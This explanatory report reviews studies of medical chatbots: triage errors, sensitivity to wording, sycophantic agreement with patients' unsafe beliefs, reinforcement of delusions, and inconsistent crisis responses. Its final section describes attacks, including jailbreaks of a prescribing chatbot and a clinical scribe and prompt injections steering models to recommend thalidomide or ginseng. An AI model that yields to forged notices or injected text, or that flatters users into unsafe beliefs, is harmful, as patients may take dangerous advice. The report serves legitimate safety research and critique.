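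In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot's advice without human users. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another with test results or examination findings, and three doctors set the appropriate urgency. The chatbot received each of the 60 texts in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of transport, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms. Each time, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

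In cases with only one right answer, the chatbot was most accurate at intermediate levels of urgency. It was correct for 93.0% of the cases that could wait weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within two days. For patients who could have stayed at home, 83 of its 128 responses recommended more care than necessary, usually one level too high and never an emergency department visit. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

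That last figure, which became the headline, comes from two illnesses. One was a severe asthma attack in a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the chatbot described the man's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but its advice gave more weight to the fact that he could still speak in full sentences. When the team tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), none of the chatbot's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. Pooling all six illnesses gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often real emergencies get the wrong advice, since that depends on how many of them are textbook cases. Girish Nadkarni,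 who co-wrote the study, told OPB that the chatbot had trouble with cases that had an "element of time", where the danger comes from how the illness is likely to develop.

A remark from a friend or relative, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious, affected recommendations in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark and in 32 with one. The effect was less dangerous than the odds ratio of 11.7 suggests, because 30 of those 32 recommendations stayed within the range the doctors accepted, and only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Some of the remarks were false alarms, which may partly explain why the shifts went almost equally in both directions. The remarks had no significant effect in cases with one right answer. Race and sex had no significant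 effect either, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

The chatbot showed crisis messages inconsistently. A banner with a helpline number appeared for only 4 of 14 texts about suicidal thoughts, and less reliably for patients who had a method in mind than for one who did not. For one patient, the banner always appeared when the text gave only his symptoms, but never when the text also included normal blood test results.

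### How much of the result comes from the answer format?

OpenAI's spokesperson told OPB that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. In a statement to Gizmodo, the company added that the study measured immediate decisions in a controlled setting, whereas follow-up questions in real conversations can change the assessment of risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued in the paper that a chatbot should do better on a clean written case than with real users, who under-report their symptoms and misapply advice, as the Oxford trial showed. This is a fair point about users who leave things out, but a weaker defence of the prompt, which told the chatbot to answer even if it would normally have asked a question first.

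*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how the prompt affected models' triage advice. The researchers first gave their own asthma case to five models, 25 times each with a forced choice of letter and 25 times each with a free answer. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When answering freely, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models were right in both formats. Based on these results, an early version of the paper attributed the failures to the format.

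The team then tested six models on the 60 original texts in four formats, using the version with a white male patient and no added remarks. A doctor checked that rewriting the texts in a patient's language had not changed their urgency.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 texts | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
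| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the forced choice helped. The paper withdraws the earlier claim that natural conversation fixes poor triage. It now argues that the format can push the result either way, and that much of the effect arises when somebody has to fit a paragraph of advice onto a four-step scale. Two language models did this, and they put every free-text answer that they scored as under-triage in the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The advice in those answers was typically to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared, which matched no step on the scale. A doctor who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

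The replication makes it hard to cite 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But it does not clear ChatGPT Health, which the team could not test because OpenAI doesn't offer it in Australia. The nearest comparison is with ChatGPT Health's own answers to the four emergency texts in the version the team used. One of those answers understated the urgency, but four are too few to say much. The team also concedes that each format produced a fresh answer, so some of the difference between formats may reflect changed advice as well as changed scoring. Most models got the asthma case without measurements wrong in every format. With the original prompt, the models sent that patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs.

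It is also hard to call the free answers safe, because about 60% of them made the decision depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading or whether the tightness came back. In a real conversation, as OpenAI also points out, the patient could reply and the model could then give a definite recommendation. But a patient who stops reading after the first answer has to apply the conditions herself, and the Oxford participants lost about half of the right suggestions at that stage. Neither the original test nor the replication included human participants, so they can't show whether "go in if your ketones are high" protects a frightened person at home.

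Smaller tests also give conflicting results. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten simulated patients, while the NHS's online symptom checker under-triaged one. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) used Japanese symptom descriptions and found that under-triage of urgent cases persisted even with settings that made the model's answers more repeatable. Five emergencies are too few to establish a low error rate, and a result for one model in Japanese may not hold for another in English. Evidence from clinics is scarce; *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, all of older tools that follow fixed rules.

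### When only the wording changes

A chatbot may be justified in changing its answer when a patient leaves out a symptom, but typing errors or an excitable tone should make no difference. *The Medium is the Message* (2025), by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT, tested whether they do. The study used a language model to alter thousands of patient notes while keeping the clinical facts. Some changes added the typos and stray spaces that a patient with limited English or little experience of computers might make. Others added hesitant phrases typical of health anxiety, or slang and dramatic expressions, and others swapped or removed words that revealed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and a smaller one built for medicine, then answered three questions about each note: should the patient manage at home, should they come in for a visit, and should they have a test or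 other resource?

According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine kinds of alteration made the models recommend self-management 7% to 9% more often, and colourful language had the largest effect. The models made about 7% more errors for women and were more likely to tell them to stay at home, even when the notes contained no explicit sign of gender. A woman writing hurriedly in her second language could therefore get worse advice than someone with the same illness who writes more neatly.

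The successor study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), added a comparison with doctors. It drew on 7,356 judgements from ten physicians and more than 226,000 responses from five models. The right answer was the majority view of three physicians on the unaltered case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. When the patient's tone became colourful, accuracy fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o and about 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, never lost more than 4 points, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

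Exaggerating a message may change the case as well as its tone, since a pain described as "really, really awful" could be a worse pain. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In these cases, averaged over all the changes of gender and tone, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. The 3.6-point fall is the better guide to how much style alone affects GPT-4o, but it also averages over milder changes, so it does not replace the 10-point drop under colourful tone. None of the five models is among the strongest now available, and the result may not apply to those that are.

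### Too little care or too much?

The two MIT studies seem to contradict each other. In the first, altered wording led models to advise more patients to stay at home. In the second, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered wording made them do so even more often.

Part of the conflict disappears once we separate a change in a model's advice from its usual level of caution. Suppose physicians would let 40 patients in 100 manage at home and a cautious model would let only 10. If typos raise the model's figure to 11, it is still far more cautious than the physicians, but the extra patient may be one who needed an appointment. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in caution between humans and models. Its human raters, who were medical students, recommended self-management more often than the models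 did, by about 37% on average.

This doesn't explain why altered wording pushed the models towards less care in 2025 and towards more in 2026, and neither does *Sense and Sensitivity*. The later study used newer models, left out the typos and stray spaces, and took its right answers from a panel of physicians, whereas the earlier one compared the models' answers with real clinical responses. Any of these differences could matter, and the choice of model certainly does, because the 2026 results differ in direction from one model to the next. For example, under some alterations Qwen2.5-32B recommended too much care less often than several other models but made more errors that the researchers classed as harmful. Running the same models on both sets of alterations would show how much each difference contributes.

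A study's results also depend on its mix of cases and on what it asks the models to decide. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for mild complaints and too little for some emergencies, so it would look overcautious in a test made up mainly of sore throats and reckless in a test made up of asthma attacks. The models in the MIT studies had to say whether the patient should be seen in person, and a clinic appointment counted as the same answer as a trip to the emergency department. Sending the man with asthma to a clinic in two days' time would have been correct by that measure but dangerously wrong by Mount Sinai's.

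## What happens when the user is mistaken, insistent or in distress?

Some patients give a chatbot too little information by leaving out a symptom, while others give it false information. A woman may be certain that two names for the same drug refer to different drugs, or a man may keep arguing until the chatbot agrees that his chest pain can wait. People in a mental-health crisis may hold false beliefs and argue for them for weeks. None of these users means any harm, but because models tend to agree with users (sycophancy), the advice is worst when users most need correction.

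### How a model learns to agree

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in their view. The developers use these choices to build a second program, called a reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

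People tend to like being agreed with. *When the market asks no price* (Niculescu, 2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 1,604 participants. Those who used a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they rated that model as higher quality.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In a common form of this training, the model ends up giving each answer with its original probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts a user's false premise in 20% of its answers before training, and that those answers score higher than the rest by exactly β. After training, the share is

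0.2*e* / (0.2*e* + 0.8),

or about 40%. If the developers halve β to push the model harder towards high scores, the share rises to 65%. Nobody has to reward falsehood on purpose, because it is enough that agreement and approval go together. Niculescu describes theoretical work by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia that reaches this conclusion in general form. The same arithmetic would make a model less sycophantic if raters reliably marked down agreement with false claims, but a rater who shares the user's mistake can't do that.

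### A drug compared with itself

A model may accept a false premise even when it has the knowledge to reject it. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen (paracetamol). Earlier work had found that all five models in the study could match such names almost perfectly. The researchers made 50 requests for text that treated the two names as different drugs, as a patient might by asking why one is safer than the other.

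GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 model did best but rejected only 21. When the models were told they could refuse, GPT-4 rejected 32 requests and GPT-4o 31, while the Llama models' results hardly changed. When the models were also told to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason. The smaller Llama model mostly refused without giving the right reason, which would help a patient less, because she would still not know that two products contain the same drug and might take a dose of each.

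The recall prompt also works only if someone knows in advance which fact matters, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore trained GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama model on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear rejections. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100 and Llama's from 30 to 99. The improvement carried over to mistakes about singers, writers and places. But of 20 reasonable requests, the retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance. That seems generous for a tool that people consult about their medicines, although 20 requests are too few to give a reliable rate.

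### Patients who push back

Those models are now old, and each request came only once. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested a more varied set of 20 models. They wrote 600 conversations in which a patient raises an unsafe belief in the first message and presses it in the next four. A physician checked the safe answer for each conversation.

| Message | What the patient does | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
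|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief or states it | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models could give the safe answer, since they rarely got the first message wrong. Unsafe agreement dipped at the third message, but this wasn't a recovery, because 46.3% of the replies there were noncommittal. Unsafe agreement was most frequent, and the first lapse came earliest, when patients played down symptoms or resisted seeking care.

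The patients' lines were fixed in advance and always came in the same order, so the test can't separate the effect of each argument from the effect of repetition. A real patient might have accepted a good explanation after the first reply. A reply full of sensible warnings still counted as unsafe if it supported the belief. Most of the 20 models were small or open, and the test included none of the largest commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe replies, at 21.9%, but it still gave at least one unsafe reply in half of its conversations, compared with 94.7% of conversations for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

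Instructing the models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9%. Letting them reason before answering delayed the first lapse in three models but made it come earlier in a fourth.

Other tests show that the timing of pressure matters. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study of medical conversations in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic when they came with the question, but less so when they came after the model had answered. In MedPRESS, claims from outside sources came fourth and agreement still rose, perhaps because the patient had already weakened the model's position. Niculescu cites simulated emergency consultations in which models gave in to between 0% and 100% of inappropriate requests, with little relation to their general ability. Sycophancy is therefore avoidable, but a more capable model won't necessarily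 avoid it.

### The man who replaced his salt

The clinical report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-known injury to a mistaken user. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

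The patient's blood bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, and the top of the reference range is 7.3. Bromide is related to chloride and can cause psychosis. Blood tests seemed to show too much chloride because the laboratory's method gives falsely high chloride readings when blood contains a lot of bromide. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still stable without antipsychotic medication two weeks after he left.

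As he improved, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He had studied nutrition at college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After reading in a ChatGPT conversation that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. The doctors think the advice probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

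The doctors never obtained the conversation. They inferred from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they can't know what he asked, whether he said he meant to eat the substitute, or whether he ignored a warning in the reply. They therefore can't tell whether the chatbot deferred to his plan or answered a chemistry question that he later misapplied. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know, which makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it.

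According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. A man who wants to change his diet may not think he is diagnosing or treating anything. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four current chatbots (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). None repeated the error, though Illingworth found important omissions in their health answers. The test was informal, and the chatbots might still make the error if the question were worded differently.

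### What a long conversation changes

When a chatbot has gone along with a user's belief twenty times, it generates its next reply from a conversation that includes those twenty replies. Agreeing again fits the pattern, and the tendency to follow that pattern probably competes with what the model learned in safety training.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers chose 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from these people's transcripts. They gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages, let it write the next reply, and had another model score that reply for 16 kinds of behaviour. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier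 messages added.

Longer conversations seem to make delusional replies more likely, beyond any effect of the model copying earlier bad replies. When the researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies showed the same behaviour, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. However, the model used to score the replies agreed with human raters only 78% of the time.

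Newer models were not consistently better in the main test, though GPT-5.4 did clearly better than GPT-4o. The original replies, mostly by GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Part of that gap exists because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original replies were harmful. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%, a fairer baseline. But GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4-turbo (32.3%), and one version of xAI's more recent Grok 4.20 had a rate of about 70%.

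Results also varied by model and type of conversation in other tests. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 colluded with a simulated user's delusions, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface. But the two models behaved much more alike in open-ended intellectual conversations, which can lead a user to a grand theory.

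Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models follow safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking policy, a user who received 100 replies would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one that did. Few people may talk for that long in one sitting. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that under 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours at a stretch on ChatGPT. But the users with the longest conversations may well include many of the most vulnerable.

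### Reassurance on demand

Answering the same question repeatedly can do harm even if every answer is accurate. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often seek reassurance about an intrusive fear, for example that they caught a disease from a door handle. An answer relieves them briefly, then the doubt returns and they ask again. In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment, patients face the fear without the ritual that normally relieves it, to learn that the disaster doesn't happen and that they can bear the uncertainty.

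Relatives of a patient with obsessive–compulsive disorder eventually tire of giving reassurance. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that a chatbot removes this limit. At any hour, a patient can rephrase the question or regenerate the answer until it addresses their exact doubt, and the chatbot may not recognise that its reassurance has become part of the illness. A test that scores each answer separately would miss this problem, because the fortieth answer about the same worry may be as correct as the first.

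The argument is plausible because reassurance from relatives often makes symptoms worse. But Zaboski and colleagues present it as a set of hypotheses, and no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with treatment.

### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. There is some overlap between the groups. With 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people.

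These estimates are rough, because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15 users in 10,000 are at risk. A detector that finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others will flag about 22 people, about 10 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty. The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse, since many distressed people would use any service this popular.

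OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had raised the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about suicide from 77% to 91%, by its own automated scoring. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings across the mental-health topics, so part of any model's error rate reflects disagreement about the right response.

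Chatbots handle explicit statements of suicidal thoughts better than indirect signs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays about suicide that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was similarly unreliable in the Mount Sinai test. Older people often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, by saying that they are a burden or by putting their affairs in order. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues put 90 questions from older adults and their carers to three chatbots, and psychiatrists rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

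| | Acceptable answers, all 90 questions | Acceptable answers, 30 high-risk questions | High-risk questions under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 78.9% | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash) | 72.2% | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) | 60.0% | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Every high-risk question called for immediate emergency or crisis care, so advice to see someone later the same day counted as under-triage. The rates correspond to 5, 8 and 11 questions out of a set of 30 that was meant to be hard rather than typical. Still, each question was complete and put no pressure on the model, and someone in crisis may not write that way.

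Users in distress can also tell a chatbot what they tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025. For months she had written to ChatGPT about her distress, in a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages, while her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know how ill she was. A therapist who hears such things can involve other people, but no one who could have done so saw what she wrote. The case doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused or hastened her death, and she might have confided in no one if it hadn't existed.

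### Case reports and evidence of cause

Several psychiatrists have described patients whose psychosis appeared or worsened while they used a chatbot heavily. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who improved little after six weeks of treatment and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. His delusions had begun before those evenings. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a new psychosis, but note that it is unclear how often such cases are new illness and how often they are existing illness getting worse.

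Case reports can suggest a mechanism, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming psychotic may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more, so the illness could cause the heavy use. A delusion about a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot caused it either. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their time into their delusions for over a century.

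In the largest study of patients, researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that they found 181 notes on 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions (11 patients). The 38 cases don't give a rate of harm. The search must have missed cases, because staff recorded chatbot use only if it came up and seemed worth noting. The researchers also had to infer harm from brief notes, and they say the study does not document a causal relationship.

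Experiments provide better evidence of causation, but for milder effects. Cheng and colleagues showed that sycophantic replies can harden people's views of a quarrel. In a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 23.4% of participants showed a pattern of growing dependence: they enjoyed the chatbot less but were more distressed by separation from it. Neither result shows that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. Chatbots plausibly worsen some existing delusions, but their ability to cause new illness remains unproven.

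Evidence of benefit is thin as well. Some patients in the Danish records also used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, was unimpressed by the trials of chatbot therapy so far and called for controlled trials as rigorous as those for other treatments. However, Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites figures showing that 18.1% of American adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2023 and that 40% of those received no treatment. Without a chatbot, these untreated adolescents may have no help at all.

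### When a person at risk behaves like an attacker

Chen and colleagues observe that malicious users, misinformed users and simple typing errors can all lead a model to produce the same false medical information. Persistence makes it even harder to tell malicious users from others. An attacker who is refused rewords the request, gives a reason and tries again. A man who wants to hear that he needn't go to hospital does the same, as do a woman with OCD who needs a more certain answer and a person in despair whom the chatbot has just directed to a helpline.

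Benign users, like attackers, are therefore more likely to get at least one unsafe reply as they send more messages. GPT-5.4-Mini had a 21.9% chance of unsafe agreement in each reply. If those chances were independent, it would have agreed unsafely at least once in 71% of five-message conversations. The actual figure was 50.3%, which means that unsafe replies clustered in some conversations, as an attacker's successes do.

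A limit on attempts, which worked well against the invented attackers, is harder to justify here. It might help the woman with OCD, whose treatment depends on not getting an answer every time, but it could cut off a suicidal person in the middle of a conversation. Refusing to go along with a user is enough to deny an attacker what he wants, but a person in danger also needs someone to ask whether she is safe. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, a small Qwen model had the lowest rate of sycophancy (9.9%) and one of the lowest rates of delusional replies, but it discouraged harm to the user or others in only 5.0% of the replies where it should have.

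## How can malicious people make medical AI harm patients?

Attackers can interfere with other people's use of medical AI, whereas a patient who presses a chatbot to agree with a mistaken belief affects only her own conversation. An attacker can tamper with a patient's question, plant false text where a medical AI system will read it, or alter the system itself. The number of people he can hurt depends largely on what access he has.

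| Attacker | Access needed | Likely motives | Likely victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at the keyboard | An account or a staff login | Obtaining drugs, fraud, mischief | The user, people who receive the drugs, or a clinician's patients |
| Third party who alters a patient's conversation | Control of her browser, her phone or a program that relays her messages | Selling a product, injuring someone | That patient |
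| Third party who plants text | A web page, or a document that ends up in a medical record | Selling a product, spreading a belief, injuring someone | Anyone whose AI system reads the text |
| Insider | Permission to change the system's instructions or retrain the model | Money, a grievance | Every patient the system serves |
| Person who corrupts training data | Text on pages that developers will collect | Spreading a belief, sabotage | Users of any model trained on the text |

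Researchers have studied attacks far more closely than they have studied attackers, so accounts of attackers' motives are mostly guesses based on what each kind of access would let someone do.

### Users who want what the system should refuse

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, got Doctronic's chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, mislabel methamphetamine and spread false claims about vaccines. According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), the chatbot changed the dose after the testers gave it a forged regulatory notice. People who are addicted to opioids or who sell them would have a reason to try the same method.

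But Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, which is separate from the service that renews prescriptions. The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* explains that the Utah service asks about a patient's medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The service covers 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, according to AlgeriaTech's *The World’s First AI Prescriber Goes Live*, so nobody could have used it to get a triple dose of OxyContin. A false statement about a blood-pressure drug might be harder to catch, and Mindgard's results don't show whether the Utah service would catch it.

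Utah's medical licensing board has urged the state to suspend the scheme. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state earlier defended the scheme by saying the system's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. That figure comes from Doctronic's own data, and critics say nobody has peer-reviewed it. Even if the figure is right, agreement on ordinary requests is poor evidence of how the system would respond to a forged document.

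The malicious user may also be a clinician. The Otago Daily Times article *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* describes Mindgard's test of Heidi, a program that writes clinical notes for 1,250 doctors and front-line staff in New Zealand's emergency departments. The testers typed requests that got Heidi to rewrite the standing instructions that limit what it may do. Heidi then offered diagnoses, which a note-taking tool is not meant to do, and explained how a doctor could steal a patient's identity.

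Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, replied that a user would have to manipulate the program deliberately and then choose to act on the result. He added that all large language models share this weakness, and that the company had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard contacted it. His argument works well for the criminal advice, since a doctor who wants it can try any other chatbot, but less well for the diagnoses. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale thinks doctors may trust a scribe more than a general chatbot because their institution has approved it. A busy doctor who unlocked the diagnostic function for convenience would be putting patients at risk without malice.

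### Changing a patient's message on its way

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) used 12 scenarios, including the one in which a chatbot steered a simulated pregnant woman towards thalidomide. In each six-turn conversation, the simulated patient described a complaint, then asked for treatment at the third turn. In half the conversations, the researchers' software added text to that request. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the model's main recommendation, at the fourth turn, was unsafe.

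In some scenarios, the added text used the patient's own details to make an unsuitable product seem appropriate. For the most dangerous drugs, the text cited invented research or guidelines. The main experiment used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. Each model went through every scenario three times with the attack and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

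The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an attack, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108. The attacks succeeded every time against the OpenAI and Google models, while Claude-3-haiku resisted six, including all three involving thalidomide. In 75 of the 108 conversations, the bad advice persisted to the sixth turn, after the patient had asked whether the treatment was safe.

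Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36 runs) for the scenarios with extremely high potential harm, and 93.3% (42 of 45) for the next level down. They seem to have swapped the two figures, because they list five scenarios with extremely high potential harm, which at nine runs each make 45 runs. The rates are so close that the correction makes little difference.

In October 2025 the team ran the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three of the strongest models then available. This time, code running in the patient's browser added the text to her first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None recommended it without the attack. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, and all three companies have since released newer models, but the result shows that the vulnerability was not limited to cheap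 models.

The experiment assumes that the attacker can alter what the patient sends, for example through a malicious browser extension or plug-in. Such software exists, but an attacker who controls the patient's browser could often change the reply on her screen too, and then even a perfect model wouldn't protect her. The experiment also can't show how models treat instructions in a web page or a medical record, because the added text arrived as part of the user's message, which developers try to make models give more weight than those sources.

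A patient who believed the advice about thalidomide would still need someone to prescribe and dispense it, but red ginseng is much easier to obtain. In five scenarios, the attack promoted red ginseng on its own to patients with conditions such as cancer, rectal bleeding and diabetes, and succeeded in all 45 runs. Patients who follow this advice may put off effective treatment. This attack is less dramatic than the one with thalidomide but looks more practical, and a ginseng seller would have a reason to carry it out.

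### False text in records, web pages and images

Many medical AI systems read documents that neither the patient nor the developer wrote. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point out that an attacker could hide instructions for the AI in a clinical note or outside document that a hospital imports into its records. The damage would depend on what the AI is allowed to do. If it only drafts discharge instructions, a clinician can still correct them. If it can edit the medication list, a harmful change may affect the patient before anyone checks it.

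A planted false statement can mislead a model even without an instruction. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) put invented details into clinical prompts, such as a non-existent syndrome or laboratory test. Medical Economics (2025) reports that, on default settings, six models treated the invention as real in 50% to 82.7% of cases, and often confidently explained the non-existent condition.

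In a larger 2026 study led by Omar, researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. In one example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models accepted misinformation more often from discharge notes than from social media, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

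A filter that searches for hidden commands would not flag the advice about milk. Developers also cannot train a model to ignore medical records, because a clinical assistant is useless without them. Honest mistakes can mislead the model in the same way as forgeries, for example when a tired doctor copies the wrong line into a discharge note.

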